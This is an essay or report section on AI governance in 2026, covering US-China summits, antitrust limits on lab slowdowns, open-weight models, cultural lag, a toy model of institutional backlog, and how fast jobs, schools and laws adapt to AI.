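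### Talks between governments in 2026

President Trump and China's President Xi signed no agreement on AI at their talks in Beijing in May 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says AI, but only because Trump dislikes the usual term, so the dialogue covers AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

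On 19 November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump called them "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China.

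None of this slows AI development, but a channel for incidents is cheap, could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and may lead to further agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Governments have less than nine years to take the equivalent step on AI if Christiano's estimates are anywhere near right.

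The labs' leaders have asked for more. On 23 September, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, and he called for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), he said that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again, and that developers should not train a model without a very strong argument that people can control it. Dario Amodei also called for global cooperation at the UN, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that Trump was opposed. Amodei considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

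Britain has proposed a compact among the G20, a group of large economies. It would include the United States and China, as well as South Korea and Japan, which make memory chips and chip-making equipment. Taiwan is not a member, so a compact that relied on tracking chips would need a separate arrangement with it.

### Antitrust law

American companies face a legal obstacle even before they talk to foreign rivals. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers usually pay more for less as a result. An agreement to delay better AI models could look very similar.

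On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

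A lab can lawfully slow down alone, and competitors can lawfully lobby together for a law that slows them all. But a lab that offers to stop if its rivals stop is proposing the kind of bargain that worries antitrust lawyers. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for labs to share safety research and testing methods. Legislation would be safer for binding speed limits, and it would also cover labs that refused to join.

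Money is another obstacle to slowing down. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed compute deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of the commitments run for years, so a company that slows down may still have to pay for the chips.

### Open-weight models

Any agreement among the leaders must also account for open-weight models from other developers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If only the leading labs paused, models as good as theirs might be free to download in less than a year.

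Gan's model suggests it could take somewhat longer, because developers who are behind learn much of what they know by reading the leaders' papers and sometimes by training models on the leaders' outputs. A slower frontier would therefore slow open models too, but only until their developers ran out of things to copy and had to rely on their own research.

Open models weaken an agreement more permanently because nobody can recall them, and each new release lets a cheat start from a more capable model. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than MIRI's treaty would allow, and many had published the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not stop people from using these models. They hope to prevent major improvements by limiting further training to 10^23 operations, but 16 undeclared H100s could do that much in about 73 days.

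An agreement that covers open releases can keep a dangerous capability inside a few monitored data centers if it is in place before the capability appears. After that, an agreement can only limit what developers add to the capability. Since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, a deal between the United States and China could cover much of the problem, but it would have to restrict what companies publish as well as what they train.

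## Whether people and institutions can keep up

An agreement among rivals may come late or cover only part of AI development. If so, how much harm follows will depend on how fast everyone else can change.

### Cultural lag and future shock

In 1922 William Ogburn, who helped compile the list of simultaneous inventions, named this problem cultural lag. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and factories, from the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to it. He thought that in modern times material culture usually changes first and the rest catches up after a delay.

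Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. When people worked with simple tools, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Factories and railways made accidents common, while judges accepted new defences that made such cases hard to win. An employer could escape liability, for instance, by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Ogburn thought that by 1850 to 1870 the United States already needed workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit. Most industrial states adopted it only around 1915. Assuming a constant accident rate, he estimated that 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

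Most of the delay in adopting workers' compensation in the United States came before any state acted. The idea was already available, since Germany had a compensation scheme in the 1880s, and once states began passing laws, 42 of the 48 had one within about a decade. Many legislatures met only every two years, and the reform helped injured workers at the expense of wealthier people. A lag can therefore persist partly because some people benefit from it.

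Ogburn admitted that lags are hard to measure. Whenever someone thinks of a better arrangement, the existing one seems overdue for change, so a critic can find a lag almost anywhere. He also expected lags to pile up as inventions came faster, perhaps until people changed many institutions at once in a revolution.

In 1965, the journalist Alvin Toffler coined the term "future shock" for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. In his 1970 book *Future Shock*, he argued that the speed of change has effects of its own, whatever the direction of the change. He predicted a "massive adaptational breakdown" unless people learned to control that speed in their own lives and in society. He found that researchers lacked an adequate theory of how people adapt, and he offered his own only as "a first approximation".

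The breakdown that Alvin Toffler warned of in *Future Shock* (1970) has not come, and futurists disagree about why. *Future Shock Revisited* (APF Compass, 2015) argues that people are more resilient than Toffler expected. In *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (Resilience, 2020), Andrew Curry argues that Toffler mistook the steepest part of an S-shaped curve for a permanent condition. Economic growth in rich countries soon slowed, and airliners stopped getting faster. Curry also thought that digital innovation was slowing, but he was wrong about that, given the progress in AI since. Still, if he is right that change slowed after 1970, people's success in coping with those decades is weak evidence that they could cope with a much faster knowledge explosion.

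### When change outruns evolution

Biologists have a harsher version of the same idea, called the rate-mismatch hypothesis. In the mid-twentieth century, the geologist Norman Newell suggested that a species dies out when its environment changes faster than it can evolve. *Relating Rates of Global Change, Evolutionary Adaptation, and Extinction* (Rothman and Petrovskii, 2026) tests this hypothesis at a global scale.

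*What happens when environmental change outpaces life's ability to adapt?* (Chu, 2026) describes how researchers derived the range of adaptation rates from theory, since nobody can watch species adapt over millions of years. The rates form a bell-shaped curve, in which most groups of animals adapt at middling rates and few adapt very slowly or very fast. If every species that is too slow dies out, the share that dies rises along an S-shaped curve as change speeds up. The researchers compared this prediction with 27 episodes from the last 450 million years in which the carbon cycle changed significantly, and it correctly predicted the severity of most mass extinctions.

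When environmental change is slow, a small increase in its speed kills few additional species, but near the middle of the curve the same increase kills many. Rothman and Petrovskii find that today's change, adjusted for its much shorter duration, is just below the point where speeding up would kill the most additional species.

A lag need not be fatal. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025) reviews models in which a population follows a steadily changing environment. As the population falls behind, natural selection usually becomes stronger and speeds up its evolution, so it can survive at a constant distance behind. But it can sustain this only up to a maximum rate of change. In some models, once the population is too far behind, selection no longer strengthens enough to stop the gap from widening, and the population dies out.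 Governments may behave similarly, since a disaster often speeds up reform but a legislature can pass only so many laws in a year.

The analogy with evolution fails in several ways, most of them encouraging. Unlike evolution, people can prepare for changes that have not happened yet. A hospital, for example, can rehearse for an attack that nobody has attempted. Countries can also copy each other's successful laws, so those laws can spread without the countries that lack them dying out. And because people cause the change they must adapt to, they may be able to slow it. But a society can survive and still suffer lasting harm, such as a permanent dictatorship.

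People can also redesign their institutions. HKS Student Policy Review's *Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth* points out that people made industrial growth manageable by inventing standard time, the metric system and national income accounts. But these changes came slowly. American railways introduced standard time zones in 1883, but Congress did not write them into law until 1918. Governments began compiling modern national accounts only in the 1930s, more than a century after industrialisation began.

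### A model of the backlog

Suppose technology creates 10 new problems this year, the number doubles every year, and institutions can handle 40 a year. After two years, problems arrive as fast as institutions can handle them, and a backlog then builds. If the number doubles only every two years, institutions can cope for four years.

More generally, suppose that the rate of new problems doubles *a* times a year and the capacity to handle them doubles *b* times a year. Problems overtake capacity after

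log₂(capacity now ÷ problems now) ÷ (a − b)

years. Here the top of the fraction is log₂(40 ÷ 10), which is 2. If *b* is at least as large as *a*, problems never overtake capacity.

| New problems double | Capacity doubles | Problems overtake capacity after | Backlog after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | Never | 2 years | about 284 |
| Every two years | Never | 4 years | about 8 |
| Every year | Every two years | 4 years | about 40 |
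| Every two years | Every four years | 8 years | none |
| Every year | Every year | Never | none |

Slowing the growth of problems therefore gives institutions more time and greatly reduces the backlog in the early years. But as long as problems keep doubling, they will overtake institutions unless capacity keeps growing too. A single round of hiring that doubled capacity to 80 would delay this by only one year at the original pace, or two at the slower one.

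Control and adaptation also depend on each other. Suppose a reform takes three years to carry out, after which institutions' capacity grows as fast as problems do. At the original pace, 80 problems a year are arriving by the time the reform is ready, twice what institutions can handle, so they never catch up. At the slower pace, only about 28 a year are arriving, so institutions stay ahead permanently. Without the reform, slowing down would only delay the point at which problems exceed capacity.

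Controlling the pace requires capable institutions. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and regulators take three years to tighten a limit on compute, the limit will be 27 times too loose by then.

The model is useful for comparing policies but not for predicting a date. Nobody has measured the real rates, and problems are not equally serious. One engineered pandemic could do more harm than a hundred routine failures. The number of new problems each year also won't keep doubling forever. If it levelled off at 80, doubling capacity once would be enough to stop the backlog growing.

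Some people reject the idea that society must keep up with AI. In *Additional Observations*, by Witte, Suchman and colleagues, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that a duty to adapt implies that AI is inevitable, when its scale depends on political and economic decisions. She is right that the growth of problems is partly a choice. But she doubts that far more advanced AI is realistic, and progress in 2026 has made that doubt much harder to sustain. People who want to limit AI will still have to adapt to whatever developers build before the limits take effect.

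### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a century of events compressed into a decade. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours and the Second World War about seven months. Physicists would test an atomic bomb some 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. During the missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov would have less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

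This version also speeds up diplomacy and institution-building, so the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form within eight months. But AI would speed up research far more than it would speed up people, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest another version, in which technology advances as it did in the real century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Officials face the same inventions and crises with a tenth of the time to understand them.

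The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first atomic bomb. If technology advanced ten times as fast while diplomacy kept its old speed, 250 years' worth of new technology would arrive before a similar treaty took effect.

AI could also increase people's capacity to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They also imagine AI negotiators that exchange secrets, find a deal and delete everything except the deal. But people might respond to very persuasive AI by distrusting all argument, including good advice. Elections and parliamentary sessions would still follow their old schedules unless somebody changed them.

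### How fast AI is spreading

New technologies have usually spread slowly. In their 2010 paper *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer ones faster. These lags measure how long a technology took to reach a country. Widespread use could take much longer.

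AI arrived far faster than that. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people in most countries could use it. Organisations have been slower to adopt AI. A quarter of US businesses use it, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited in Fortune's December 2026 article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Gallup reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

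Using a tool is also easier than benefiting from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This looks more like delay than resistance. Electric motors similarly brought large gains to American factories only after owners rearranged their buildings and work around them, decades after the motors went on sale.

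### Jobs and careers

Call centers are an early test of how workers adapt, because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call center employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline, about 2% a year, was slow enough for many workers to find something else. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

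The decline is not universal. The Straits Times reported in November that contact center and business process firms in the Philippines had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association. One possible reason is that companies are still moving work to cheaper countries while they automate it, in which case the decline may only be delayed in the Philippines.

Students have reacted faster than most employers. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years, these programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students, although undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly. Journalists attribute the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs.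 If that is correct, students are adapting in advance, but they have to guess what the job market will be like, since someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030.

Young mathematicians are reconsidering their careers too. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, so that release cannot explain the figure. However, these were expectations, and some respondents may still stay. Respondents may also have been more worried than colleagues who didn't answer.

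Leaving a shrinking profession can be sensible for each person and still make society less able to cope. Society needs people to understand machine-made proofs, decide which matter, and inspect the software that AI writes. If too many students avoid these subjects, the capacity in the backlog model will shrink as problems multiply. Universities could reduce this risk by training people to check and interpret AI's work, but a new degree programme takes years to design and fill.

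### Schools and laws

Schools have resisted more openly. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, the New York ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students.

There is little good evidence on whether AI helps students learn. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Education Week described a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A school ban on AI makes sense as a way to gain time for better studies, but it is less useful if districts do not run any, and students can still use AI at home. By the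 time researchers publish a careful trial, students may be using a much stronger model.

Lawmaking provides the clearest evidence of delay. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had barely considered. Many of the Act's obligations were due to apply later, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of them by up to 16 months.

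AI capabilities can change greatly between a law's proposal and its entry into force. METR tracks them with a time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Over the 39 months the Act took, a horizon that doubled every seven months would grow about 48-fold. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow about 1,800-fold.

Narrower laws can take effect faster. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, came into force in January 2026, about a year after it was introduced. Amodei, whose company Anthropic backed the bill, says the company favoured transparency laws at the time because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the most important ones. That caution was reasonable, but it used up some of the time available to regulate.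 Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, but worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind.

Legislatures can act quickly when they agree there is an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a $2 trillion relief package just over two weeks after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Much of the usual delay therefore comes from priorities and disagreement rather than a fixed limit on how fast people can write laws. But spending money is easier than designing a new regulator, and waiting for an emergency is dangerous when the first one might be irreversible.

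### What slow adoption protects against

Slow adoption limits the harms that grow with use, which is the strongest part of the case for treating AI as a normal technology. Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects one loan application in a hundred. If a quarter of banks use it, most applicants are not exposed, and the other banks can learn from the first complaints. Job losses are also more gradual when firms take years to reorganise.

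Other harms need only one user or one laboratory. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt it. A lab can use its own models before any customer does, and labs are among the fastest adopters. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code months before the survey in which three quarters of American businesses did not use AI. The attack on Hugging Face also began during a lab's own tests.

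Slow adoption could in principle restrain the labs by limiting their revenue, but so far it has not, because that revenue has still grown very quickly. Slow adoption can also add to the danger, because organisations that rarely use AI are also slow to use it for defence. Their leaders may judge the technology by the modest tools in their own offices and see little reason to hurry.

Laws can have the same gap. The EU's AI Act mostly applies to systems that companies sell or put into service, and largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A lab that kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one could therefore go through much of an intelligence explosion before many of the Act's rules applied.
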